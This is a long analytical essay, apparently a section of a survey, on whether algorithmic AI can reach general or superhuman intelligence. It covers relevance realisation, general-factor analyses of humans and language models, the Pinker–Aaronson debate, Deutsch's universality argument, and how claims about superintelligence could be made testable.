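Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that only organisms can exploit new affordances, the opportunities that surroundings offer an agent. Their general example is the use of an object. They argue that algorithms can't deal with all of an object's uses because nobody can list them in advance. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is out of reach for current, algorithmic AI research.

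The list of uses for a brick has no obvious end. People build with bricks, but a brick can also hold a door open because it is heavy, or warm a bed because it cools slowly after being heated. It can also be ground up to colour paint. Each use depends on a different property, and new objects create further uses. Before mobile phones existed, nobody could have leaned one against a brick to film something.

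We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on the agent, its goals and everything else around it.
2. An algorithm can only choose among possibilities that someone has defined in advance.
3. Organisms find uses that nobody has defined in advance.
4. Organisms therefore do something that no algorithm can do.

Steps 1 and 3 are plausible, but step 2 is ambiguous. A programmer decides what instructions a program has, but doesn't have to list the results. Even the four-state adding machine produces sums that nobody wrote down. Suppose a robot arm can receive any of 20 commands at each moment. There are about 10⁶⁵ sequences of 50 commands, and they include every use the arm could make of a brick in 50 commands, even uses nobody has thought of. A person's muscles similarly limit what she can do with a brick, but they don't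 contain a list of its uses.

The harder problem is choosing what to try. A robot that tried a billion sequences a second would need about 3 × 10⁴⁸ years to try them all, so it has to recognise that almost none are worth trying. The theory of relevance realisation addresses this problem. As *Realize What Matters* (2026) explains, John Vervaeke and his colleagues proposed in 2012 that people solve otherwise intractable problems by focusing on relevant information and structure. What is relevant depends on the task and changes as the person interacts with the world. Someone with a cold bed thinks about how well the brick holds heat and ignores its colour. If the towel starts to scorch, its thickness becomes relevant too.

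Johannes Jaeger, Anna Riedl, Alex Djedovic, Vervaeke and Denis Walsh hold that no algorithm can do this. The subtitle of their *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) calls agency and cognition "fundamentally not computational". *Realize What Matters*, however, turns the theory into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. This doesn't refute Jaeger and his co-authors, because a program can follow principles taken from a process without reproducing the whole process. But it means they need to say what such a program leaves out and which tasks it will therefore fail at.

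The theory of relevance applies to organisms in general, so bacteria are a fair test. A short computation describes how *E. coli* steers. Evolution determined which chemicals matter to the cell, and the individual cell doesn't work this out again while it swims, so it will pursue an attractant that it can't use as food. A defender of the theory could say that the search for relevance took place among the bacterium's ancestors, or that it takes place in how the cell regulates its whole chemistry. Either way, the defender would be conceding that the cell's steering doesn't exceed an algorithm.

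One reply is that an open-ended learning system can discover uses for objects without being given a list. It can start with a few movements and a way to recognise success, keep the movements that help, and combine them to attempt harder tasks. For example, a robot that has learned to hold down paper with heavy objects might try putting a brick on a tent flap without being told that bricks can hold down tents, because its experience narrows the search.

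The evidence from existing systems is mixed. Gangloff and Hůla's networks did worst on the least familiar rules, which supports the critics' view that some learning systems handle real novelty badly. But one network improved greatly after training on other rules of the same type, which would be hard to explain if the networks failed simply because they run algorithms.

The claim that only organisms find new uses for objects becomes testable if someone specifies in advance what counts as new, for example a use that appears in neither the program nor the training data. A machine that found such a use would refute the claim. Critics could say that any use a robot finds was already implicit in its commands and learning method, but by that standard nothing a person does with her hands is new either. Whether a use is new is hard to check for a language model, because its training data may already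 describe many uses for bricks.

Some critics claim that a machine's actions don't come from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* takes this to be about memory, and replies that language models have memory in their weights and in the text they are currently processing. This answers the point about memory, but the critics also mean the way organisms build themselves. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living things can set their own goals because they make themselves, whereas algorithms do not. But having one's own goals is different from being good at achieving goals, since a person can win at chess without wanting to play.

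Suppose a computer simulated a person, a brick and a room in enough physical detail. If the simulated person found a new use for the brick, an algorithm would have found it. To avoid this conclusion, anyone who claims that cognition exceeds computation has to argue either that no program can reproduce the physics of living things, or that any simulation would go wrong in a way that removed the ability to find new uses.

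Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the brain is a complex system, in which the states of the parts and their interactions affect each other, and that nobody can model such a system accurately enough. Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that they show at most that current mathematical methods can't do it, and adds that we may not need a perfect model. He had earlier pointed out that the experts they cite on complex systems describe these systems as algorithmic. As Rapaport observes, Smith's comparison of optimism about AI to belief in perpetual motion fails because physics gives us independent reasons to rule out perpetual motion, whereas he and Smith disagree about whether there are any such reasons against AI.

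A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, shows why exact prediction may be unnecessary. Two of them released from almost the same position soon move very differently, so no simulation can follow a particular one for long. But the simulated pendulum still swings like a double pendulum. Similarly, a simulated person might say something the original wouldn't have said and still be just as good at finding uses for bricks.

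The simulation reply works only if a program can reproduce all the relevant physics, which nobody has proved. Even then, it would refute only the claim that no algorithm can find new uses. It wouldn't show that a practical algorithm can, because simulating a person in molecular detail is far beyond any existing computer.

### Requirements at several levels

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that computational architecture alone can't provide general intelligence. He draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 requirements, and examines six in detail:

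| Requirement | Level | What a system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol grounding | Contact with the world | Symbols connected to things as well as to other symbols |
| Causal reasoning | Computation | A grasp of what an action would change, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Embodiment | Biology | Concepts shaped by having a body |
| Cultural transmission | Culture | A part in building knowledge across generations |
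| Institutional intelligence | Institutions | A part in rule-governed bodies such as courts |
| Incentive compatibility | Incentives | The ability to deal with others who have different aims and private information |

Bakshi's argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held in 1974 that sciences such as economics don't reduce to physics. Money, for example, can be coins, shells or entries in a bank's database. These have no physical property in common that makes them money, so no law of physics can replace the laws of economics. Bakshi admits that he is extending this argument to intelligence by analogy. He holds that the requirements belong to different levels of description and that none reduces to another. He infers that no single advance in architecture, and no amount of scaling by itself, can produce artificial general intelligence.

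Fodor's argument is an odd basis for doubting that computers could be intelligent. It relies on the same higher-level property being able to exist in many materials, which makes intelligence in silicon easier to believe. Money, for example, can be held as computer records even though economics may not reduce to physics. Similarly, a chess program's plan to attack the king doesn't appear in any single machine instruction, yet the computer only carries out such instructions.

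Two properties can also be distinct and still improve together, as a child's height and weight do. Bakshi points out that a system could connect all its symbols to the world and still know only which things occur together, not what causes what. So grounding doesn't guarantee causal reasoning, but the same training could provide both. A robot that pushes objects and watches what happens is learning both what "cup" refers to and what makes a cup fall.

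Bakshi makes five predictions. One is that progress in symbol grounding won't carry over to causal reasoning. He would consider it refuted if scores for the two correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models tested within the same year. This is a clearer test than the other critics offer. But the scores could correlate because larger models do better at everything, even if neither ability explained the other. A high correlation would therefore count against his claim about how AI progresses without showing that one requirement reduces to another.

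His evidence from the ARC tests is weak. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first version in December 2024 using a huge amount of computing, while the best entry in the 2025 competition scored about 24% on the second. Newer systems have passed that 24%. Both versions also consist of grid puzzles, so the gap between the scores cannot show that gains at one level fail to carry over to another.

Some of the requirements concern a system's status more than its ability. Bakshi says that a system whose symbols aren't grounded in physical reality can't be a witness or a party to a contract, but a system excluded from both roles could still predict very accurately how a court would rule. He accepts that the evidence doesn't rule out general intelligence in a system without a body, and he doesn't claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible. His working definition, the capacity to acquire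 and use competencies in any domain, is about ability and builds on Legg and Hutter and on Chollet. His list is therefore more useful as a guide to what a broad test should include than as an objection to a computational definition.

### Rapaport's case for computability

Rapaport argues that intelligence, which he prefers to call "cognition", is probably computable. Programs already do many of the things that count as cognition, including recognising objects, proving theorems and using language to some extent. Nobody has produced a generally accepted proof that any essential part of cognition is uncomputable. He allows that subjective experience, which isn't an ability, may be an exception. He concludes that there is no scientific reason to think we can't eventually show that cognition is computable, and he treats its computability as a working hypothesis.

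The history of AI gives him some support. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that computers would not play chess well, but they later did. Dreyfus also argued that people rely on tacit knowledge, which they can't put into explicit rules. He may have been right about the rule-based programs of the time, but neural networks have since learned much of this knowledge from examples. The argument from relevance resembles Dreyfus's, so its supporters need to explain why the same thing won't happen again.

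The lack of a proof that cognition exceeds computation is much weaker evidence. Rapaport himself says that "cognition" is an informal term, and that a mathematical proof can't apply to it until someone makes part of it exact. If so, critics would probably lack a proof about cognition as a whole even if they were right. He also suggests that an uncomputable feature might not be essential to cognition. But a defender who can always remove the difficult cases from the definition can't be refuted. The claim that cognition is "probably computable" therefore depends mostly on the abilities that programs have already acquired, and it is most convincing for similar abilities.

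### Simulation and definition

Rapaport distinguishes the claim that the brain is a computer from the claim that what the brain does is computable, and defends only the second. A geometry problem from the computer scientist and philosopher Aaron Sloman illustrates the difference. The problem is to work out how the numbers of vertices, edges and faces change when we slice one corner off a cube. The cut removes one vertex and adds three, so the total goes from 8 to 10. The edges go from 12 to 15 and the faces from 6 to 7. In general, a cut just below a vertex where k edges meet adds a net k − 1 vertices, k edges and one face.

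Sloman believes that people discover such facts through an ancient form of spatial reasoning that digital computers can't replicate. Rapaport replies that a program only has to reach the same results, by any method. A program that applies the formula will reach them for any k. But people can also discover the formula, so his reply is complete only if some program can make such discoveries too.

The claim that a computer can simulate a process is much weaker than the claim that computation defines it. If physics is computable, a computer can in principle simulate anything, including a stomach. This doesn't make digestion a kind of computation, because simulated acid doesn't digest food. Computation defines a process only if anything that carries out the same computation also carries out the process.

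| Process | Does a simulation do the real thing? |
|---|---|
| Digesting food | No |
| A hurricane | No, although it could soak simulated people |
| Adding 2 and 3 | Yes, because the answer is 5 either way |
| Playing chess | Yes, because its moves can beat a real opponent |
| Steering a boat | Only if it controls a real rudder |

Simulating an intellectual ability produces real results, as simulating addition or chess does. If a simulated person proves a theorem, we have a proof, and if she thinks of a new use for a brick, we can try it. Physical skills are more like steering, because they also need a suitable body.

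Two chess programs can be equally good and work in quite different ways, so no particular computation defines an ability. A computational definition of ability only has to express, in computational terms, how much a system achieves and in which environments. Similarly, we can state a horse's power in watts without assuming that the horse runs on electricity.

An uncomputable process in nature would be a bigger problem for Legg and Hutter's intelligence score if it occurred in the environment than if it occurred in the agent. The score can be applied to uncomputable agents, but it sums results only over computable environments. An agent's skill at handling processes whose probabilities no program could approximate would therefore not count toward its score.

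## Placing minds above and below the human level on one scale

We can compare a horse and an engine in watts because each has a single power output at any moment. A system's ability to achieve goals consists of many results, one for each environment, so we have to combine them before we can rank it against another system. Legg and Hutter combine them using weights that depend on the choice of reference machine, and a different choice can reverse the ranking. If no set of weights is better than the rest, it isn't clear what "more intelligent than a person" means.

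### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI progresses along a single line from narrow skill through the human level to superintelligence. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. Measuring it with one number requires sorting goals and environments into types, deciding how much each type counts and choosing a formula. Equally plausible choices would give the same system very different scores.

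Using people as the standard doesn't solve this. People learn language easily and find abstract logic hard, while for some machines the reverse is true. It's also unclear which human abilities to include. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to combine it with solving verbal puzzles in a single measure. If we leave vision out, though, we ignore a large part of what brains do and of what AI researchers have tried to reproduce.

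Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others. Their main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can make it mislabel a picture by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of the images that people can't see, which counts against critics' conclusion that the classifier has learned nothing about the objects. People also make odd mistakes, such as falling for optical illusions. Neither one absurd error nor a high IQ score is therefore good evidence about whether a system has general ability.

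According to The New Atlantis, the writer Kevin Kelly had earlier drawn the stronger conclusion that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, because intelligence has more than one dimension. This doesn't follow, because a system that beats another in every domain ranks higher under any set of positive weights. The choice of weights affects the ranking only when each system beats the other in at least one domain.

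If abilities were unrelated, one randomly chosen mind would rarely beat another in every domain. Suppose two agents compete in ten domains, each is equally likely to win any of them, and the results are independent. A given agent wins all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, so the chance that either does is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in "virtually all" domains. If winning nine out of ten is enough, the chance rises to 22/2¹⁰, or about 2%. If we divide the same abilities into twenty independent domains and require a win in all of them, the chance falls to about 0.0002%. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so no agent can beat another in all of them.

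However, developers don't pick minds at random. If they improved a system until it had a 95% chance of beating a person in each of the ten domains, it would win all ten about 60% of the time, even if the results were independent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. That may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale.

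Comparisons below the human level raise the same difficulty. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, and some fish detect electric fields that people can't sense. An examiner can remove part of the animals' advantage by showing people the readings on a screen, but then has to decide whether people had lacked intelligence or only equipment.

### Correlated abilities in people and language models

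In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Researchers now usually calculate g as the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, and that versions of g from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

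Correlations of this size make it much more likely that one person will outscore another in every domain. Suppose scores in ten domains follow a bell curve and every pair of domains correlates at 0.5, so that the first component accounts for 55% of the variation. The gaps between two people's scores behave like the differences between ten independent random numbers and a shared eleventh, all drawn from the same distribution. The first person scores higher in every domain if the shared number is the lowest of the eleven, and lower in every domain if it is the highest. The chance that one of them leads in all ten is 2/11, or 18%, about ninety times what it would be if the scores were independent. In the other 82% of cases, each person scores higher in at least one domain.

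Psychologists disagree about why the tests correlate. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, a single cause behind every score. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. Another theory is that abilities help one another develop, as when reading enlarges a child's vocabulary. If either of the last two theories is right, g is still a useful summary of the scores, but more intelligent people may not have more of any single thing.

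Krakauer looked for a similar factor in AI by treating language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough scores to compare in pairs, and all 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. If ten domains correlated this strongly, then in about half of all pairs of models, one model would beat the other in all ten.

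The main analysis used five benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

| Models compared | Number of models | Variation due to the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same models, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

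The first row exaggerates how closely the abilities are linked, because later models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. The factor was weaker in this analysis but still strong. He also mentions a larger study by Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models.

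To test whether chance could produce the factor, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times. The first component of the real scores was stronger than chance would explain in every set he tested, including both groups of seven. No second component passed the test. A separate analysis of four benchmarks found a possible second factor after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared, but it included only four models, too few for the test.

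Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to specialisation, as developers moved from building larger models to different designs. Each group had only seven models, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference. The tests may also have become less informative. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when models score near the top of a test, small chance differences make up more of the remaining variation.

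He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. After he removed the factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the method produces negative correlations even if there are no trade-offs. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to almost zero. If those scores are equally variable, their average correlation has to be about −0.25. The pattern of pairs is more informative. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

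### Extending the factor to other minds

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts human g but rejects superintelligence. The writer Sarah Constantin replied that g might support the idea of superintelligence. According to Aaronson's summary in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, she suggested that if g measures something real in people, it may still make sense well beyond the highest human value.

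Pinker answered that g measures only differences between people, within the human range. He compared it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may tend to be better fencers, but that doesn't explain how bodies work or what a "superathlete" would be. He added that if superintelligence meant enormous IQ scores, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

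A small calculation supports him. Suppose an IQ test has ten equally weighted parts, and a program scores 100 standard deviations above the human average at recalling digits and 4 below it on each of the other nine. Its average is (100 − 36)/10, or 6.4 standard deviations above the human mean, far beyond any person. Among people, a very high total nearly always means good results on most parts, because the parts correlate, but this program reaches its total despite doing very badly on nine of the ten.

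The same problem arises if we combine two populations that each have a general factor. Suppose that within a group of people, and within a group of machines, those that remember more text also reason better. If the machines all remember far more than the people but reason slightly worse, memory and reasoning may correlate negatively in the combined group. A factor calculated from the people would then rank the machines differently from a factor calculated from the machines.

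A general factor describes a particular population's results on a particular set of tests. People share a basic brain structure and much of their upbringing, while language models share training text and design methods. Either kind of similarity could produce a factor, but neither applies to bacteria. Even within Krakauer's data, adding one model, DeepSeek V3, noticeably changed the factor's weights on the five benchmarks. Constantin's argument would need evidence that the same factor appears, with roughly the same weights, across very different kinds of minds.

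### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

The debate had begun a month before, when Aaronson (2022) published Pinker's objections with his own reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker found most accounts of artificial general intelligence either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical. He preferred to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. On that view there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and he expected "just better and better gadgets".

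Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, but offered the example of a computer simulating Albert Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, with thousands of copies working together. People would soon have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out what the simulations proposed.

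Pinker objected that Einstein was brilliant only in certain subjects. In politics, Einstein thought that only a world government could save mankind, and Pinker argued that a machine that gave this advice in seconds instead of years wouldn't be superintelligent. This is a fair objection to calling a sped-up Einstein superintelligent, but it is weaker against a group with experts in every field, since one good economist is enough to make the group good at economics.

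In the second exchange, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, great strength, X-ray vision and so on, and would recognise it on sight. But Pinker argued that no single kind of physiology provides all of these, and that nobody will build such a being by scaling up steroids. Aaronson replied that a concept is coherent if we could recognise an instance of it. By that standard, a perpetual motion machine is coherent but physically impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. If Pinker accepted that people could recognise superintelligence, Aaronson argued, the remaining question was whether it was possible.

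Pinker then explained that he meant the word corresponded to no single phenomenon in the world. Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears of a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably ask why one "superpower" should provide all of these, but the digital computer does provide them all.

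Pinker's point about mechanisms is a good reason not to treat intelligence as a substance that a machine can have more of. But Bostrom's definition is only about performance, so a machine with a separate mechanism for each domain could meet it. Pinker had another reason to doubt that anyone would build one. In the 1960s people predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are physically possible but would cost too much for too little benefit. This objection is about costs and incentives, and it makes sense only if the idea of superintelligence does.

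### Whether people can already explain everything

The device that Aaronson's sceptic doubted is a universal machine. It can do so many things because it can run any program. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people are universal too, and therefore that no mind could understand something that people never could. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond people as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

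Deutsch gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A brain can run any program, apart from limits on its speed and memory.
2. People can extend both with whatever technology a faster mind uses, just as they already use pencil and paper.
3. If some idea needed a special piece of brain, that piece would itself be doing a computation, so an artificial part could replace it.
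4. People can therefore reach any explanation that another mind can reach.

Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey and can't, for example, add up a bank deposit slip. It seems unlikely that they could all explain quantum computing. Deutsch attributed nearly all of this to software, meaning what people have learned and want to learn. He compared it to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to study it. Patel then mentioned that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured cause might explain this, such as adults giving similar treatment to children who look alike. That is possible, but his theory is hard to test if he can always appeal to an unknown cause.

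This dispute matters less than it seems for measuring ability, because someone who can't add up the slip today would fail a test that included it, whether the cause is hardware or software. Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired its neurons in enough detail. If he is right, the range of programs a brain could run in principle doesn't separate apes from people, so we can't use it to measure how intelligent either is.

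The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram makes a broader claim, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which implies that a wide range of systems, including some with very simple rules, perform equally sophisticated computations. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, Wolfram (2017) concludes that brains are no more sophisticated than many systems in nature, including the weather. But a storm doesn't pursue goals, so equal sophistication in his sense doesn't imply equal ability.

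In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram leaves room for minds above the human level. He says that brains do something weaker than general computation, finding shortcuts that reduce large amounts of sensory data to a few decisions. Many processes have no general shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to follow every step. However, he thinks that these processes always contain some regularities that allow prediction, and that a bigger brain could keep more of these regularities in mind at once. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, for example, and a larger brain might use millions.

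A difference of degree, such as in working memory capacity, can determine what a mind understands. Adults can hold about five to seven items in working memory. Most people find "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was old" hard to follow, although its grammar follows a simple rule and it means only that the cat chased the rat that ate the old cheese. With a pencil, a patient reader could untangle a sentence with twenty such layers. But writing things down might not be enough to follow an argument that required seeing how hundreds of facts bear on one another.

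A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* similarly argues that carrying out the steps of a computation isn't the same as understanding it. A small child could follow the rules of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, without knowing what they were for, and couldn't work them out again after forgetting them. The commenter accepts that better hardware, if it became part of a person's mind, might allow that person to understand anything. But such a person would be well above the present human level. Deutsch's argument then shows that people might become superintelligent, and gives no reason to think superintelligence impossible.

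According to Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the idea that the human level is a special threshold comes from the Church–Turing thesis. But no person or real computer has a Turing machine's unlimited time and memory, so people and computers both fall short of full universality, by different amounts.

Two universal learners can also need very different amounts of experience. Pinker notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about half a trillion words, equivalent to 10,000 years of continuous speech. Children speak fairly well after three years. By this measure, the child learned more than 3,000 times as efficiently, though GPT-3 also picked up facts that no child knows. A future machine could reverse the gap and learn from far less experience than a person needs.

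### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. Deutsch's argument allows for speed superintelligence, since he accepts that minds differ in speed.

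The value of faster thinking depends on the task. Pinker points out that scientists have to wait for experiments, which take just as long however fast the scientists think. If a research project is half thinking and half waiting, someone who thinks a thousand times faster finishes it only about twice as fast. If thinking takes up 99% of the time, they finish about 91 times as fast. Speed therefore helps a mathematician much more than a doctor running a ten-year trial.

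Pinker also argues that speed helps little with very large searches. Suppose the number of possible theories doubles with each extra bit of length. A thousandfold increase in speed then lets a scientist search theories only about ten bits longer in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson replied that his example sped up a mind that already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. He is right that the simulation would repeat Einstein's discoveries sooner. Pinker's point applies to theories that Einstein would have missed, because the simulation might just search more of the wrong places.

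The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that speed alone doesn't add intelligence, giving the example of a fast-thinking dog. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tested the claim on a simulated dog. He adds that an old Intel 286 processor was too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if sped up. Speed can therefore turn failure into success when a task has a deadline and the system already has a suitable method, which the dog may lack.

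The value of adding minds to a group depends on how much they differ. If 101 advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If they are exact copies that make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 60% of the time. A thousand copies of one mind can divide up a large task, but they may all miss the same error. Aaronson's mixture of scientists and artists would be a better collective than a thousand Einsteins, at least for questions outside physics.

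Quality matters most in large searches. A theory 100 bits long is one of about 10³⁰ possibilities. A searcher who can correctly settle every second bit without trying both options has only 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, to search. This cuts the search time by a factor of about 10¹⁵, compared with 1,000 for the fast Einstein. The better searcher doesn't need any concept that people are unable to grasp, so quality superintelligence is compatible with Deutsch's claim that people could eventually understand every explanation, although the searcher might have to find an explanation before people could understand it.

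Aaronson gives biological reasons to think that people are well below what is possible. The width of the birth canal and the need for energy limited the brain's size, and natural selection didn't favor skill at abstract mathematics. He imagines a machine whose insight exceeds von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. This comparison assumes that the two gaps are of the same kind, which g isn't enough to establish.

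Intelligence above the human level is also limited, both by Bennett's upper bound and by physical limits on computing such as the speed of light, though Yampolskiy thinks the physical limits may be too remote to matter in practice. Some tasks have much nearer limits. Computers have solved draughts, so no future machine can improve on the best existing play, and no machine, however intelligent, can write a program that settles every case of the halting problem. How far a machine could surpass people therefore depends on the task, from not at all in noughts and crosses to perhaps a great deal in designing medicines.

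## Stating claims about superintelligence so that evidence can refute them

No observation could refute Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a definition only fixes what a word means. A definition can still be poor if it fits the ordinary concept badly. Choi named in advance the kinds of system that would count against his measure, but finding one would show only this kind of poor fit. Claims that use a definition, such as "GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI launched in September 2026, is a superintelligence" and "nobody will build a superintelligence before 2040", could be false, but whether evidence could ever show this depends on their wording.

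### The logical form of a claim

"A superintelligence is possible" means that at least one such system could exist. Building one would confirm the claim, but failed attempts wouldn't refute it, since the next might succeed. A proof that superintelligence contradicts the laws of physics would refute it, but nobody has produced such a proof. Test results can still make the claim more or less plausible. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the view that machines can't surpass people overall becomes harder to defend as machines outperform people in more domains.

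One person who does better at one task refutes the claim "This system beats every person at everything", but no finite number of wins can prove it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this asymmetry famous in the 1930s. A single case can also refute "No machine will ever do X". Fox mentions past claims that no machine would invent logical proofs or beat a 9-dan professional at Go, and machines have since done both. No failure can refute "A machine will one day do X" unless the claim includes a date.

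Bostrom's phrase "virtually all" domains lets a system's supporters call any failure an exception. Agreeing on a percentage doesn't help unless there is also an agreed list of domains. A system that beats people in nine domains out of ten scores 90%, but if someone splits the tenth into five and the system loses in all of them, it scores 9 out of 14, or 64%.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
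|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence is possible | No finite set of tests | One example |
| Someone will build one by the end of 2035 | Its absence on that date | One example by then |
| This system beats every person at everything | One person who does better at one task | No finite set of tests |
| It beats people in virtually all domains | Nothing, until someone lists the domains | Nothing, until someone lists the domains |
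| It beats ten named specialists in at least 18 of these 20 domains | Failure in three domains | Success in 18 |

Even a single counterexample has to be interpreted carefully. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test from November 2026 in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, played a toy piano perfectly, but none of the nine got any laundry into a washing machine. Most people can load a washing machine, so the models seem to be another case of uneven abilities.

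However, Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, and a person who had to control the same robot by writing code might fail too. Performance also depends on the control software. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts, then in all 10 after engineers changed the software it used to control the arms. The laundry result therefore counts against a claim about the models with that robot and those controls, but it doesn't show what they could do with better ones.

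Some claims are too vague for any result to refute. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, predicted when people would later say artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created. He said "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He gave no test that the model could fail. OpenAI's definition of AGI is more useful because it includes a standard of economic work. But EconoTimes noted in late October 2026 that the company had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark for such work.

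Most claims about ability are also statistical. Suppose a company says its program wins at least 90% of its games against the best human player. If it wins 8 games out of 10, the result doesn't refute the claim, because a program that really wins 90% of its games would win 8 or fewer about 26% of the time. If it wins 80 out of 100, the result is strong evidence against the claim, because such a program would win 80 or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. Since the same win rate can be weak or strong evidence depending on the number of games, anyone who makes such a claim should say how many games would test it.

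### Reaching a verdict from part of the evidence

Legg and Hutter's score covers infinitely many environments, but a finite number of tests can sometimes settle which of two agents scores higher. Suppose the environments tested so far hold 0.6 of the weight, and A earns a weighted average of 0.9 in them while B earns 0.5. A leads by 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.24. The total weight is at most 1, so the untested environments hold at most 0.4, and B could still overtake A by earning the full reward in all of them while A earned nothing. If the averages are the same once the tested environments hold 0.8 of the weight, A leads by 0.32 and B can gain at most 0.2, so A must have the higher score.

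| Weight tested | A's lead | Most that B could gain | Is A certain to score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.2 | Yes |

If the average gap is d, the verdict is certain once the tested weight exceeds 1/(1 + d). With a gap of 0.4, about 0.71 of the weight must be tested, and with a gap of 0.1, about 0.91. Even with the largest possible gap, 1, more than half must be tested.

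The examiner can't calculate these weights exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. But any program that produces an environment sets a minimum for that environment's weight. If the shortest program found so far has 3 bits, the weight is at least 0.125. The examiner can use these minimum weights and treat the rest as unknown. If an environment's true weight is higher, the extra comes out of the unknown part, for which the examiner has already assumed the worst.

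But the method may never produce a result. If the weights on some machine added up to only 0.6, an examiner could test every environment without reaching 0.71, and might have no way to know that none were left.

Random sampling, which Legg and Veness used, needs far less testing but carries some risk of error. If an examiner draws 1,000 environments by their method and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average gap in the sample will be within 0.09 of the true gap at least 95% of the time. A measured gap of 0.05 would then be strong evidence against the claim that A scores at least 0.2 higher. Since real trials must end, the claim must include the number of turns they last.

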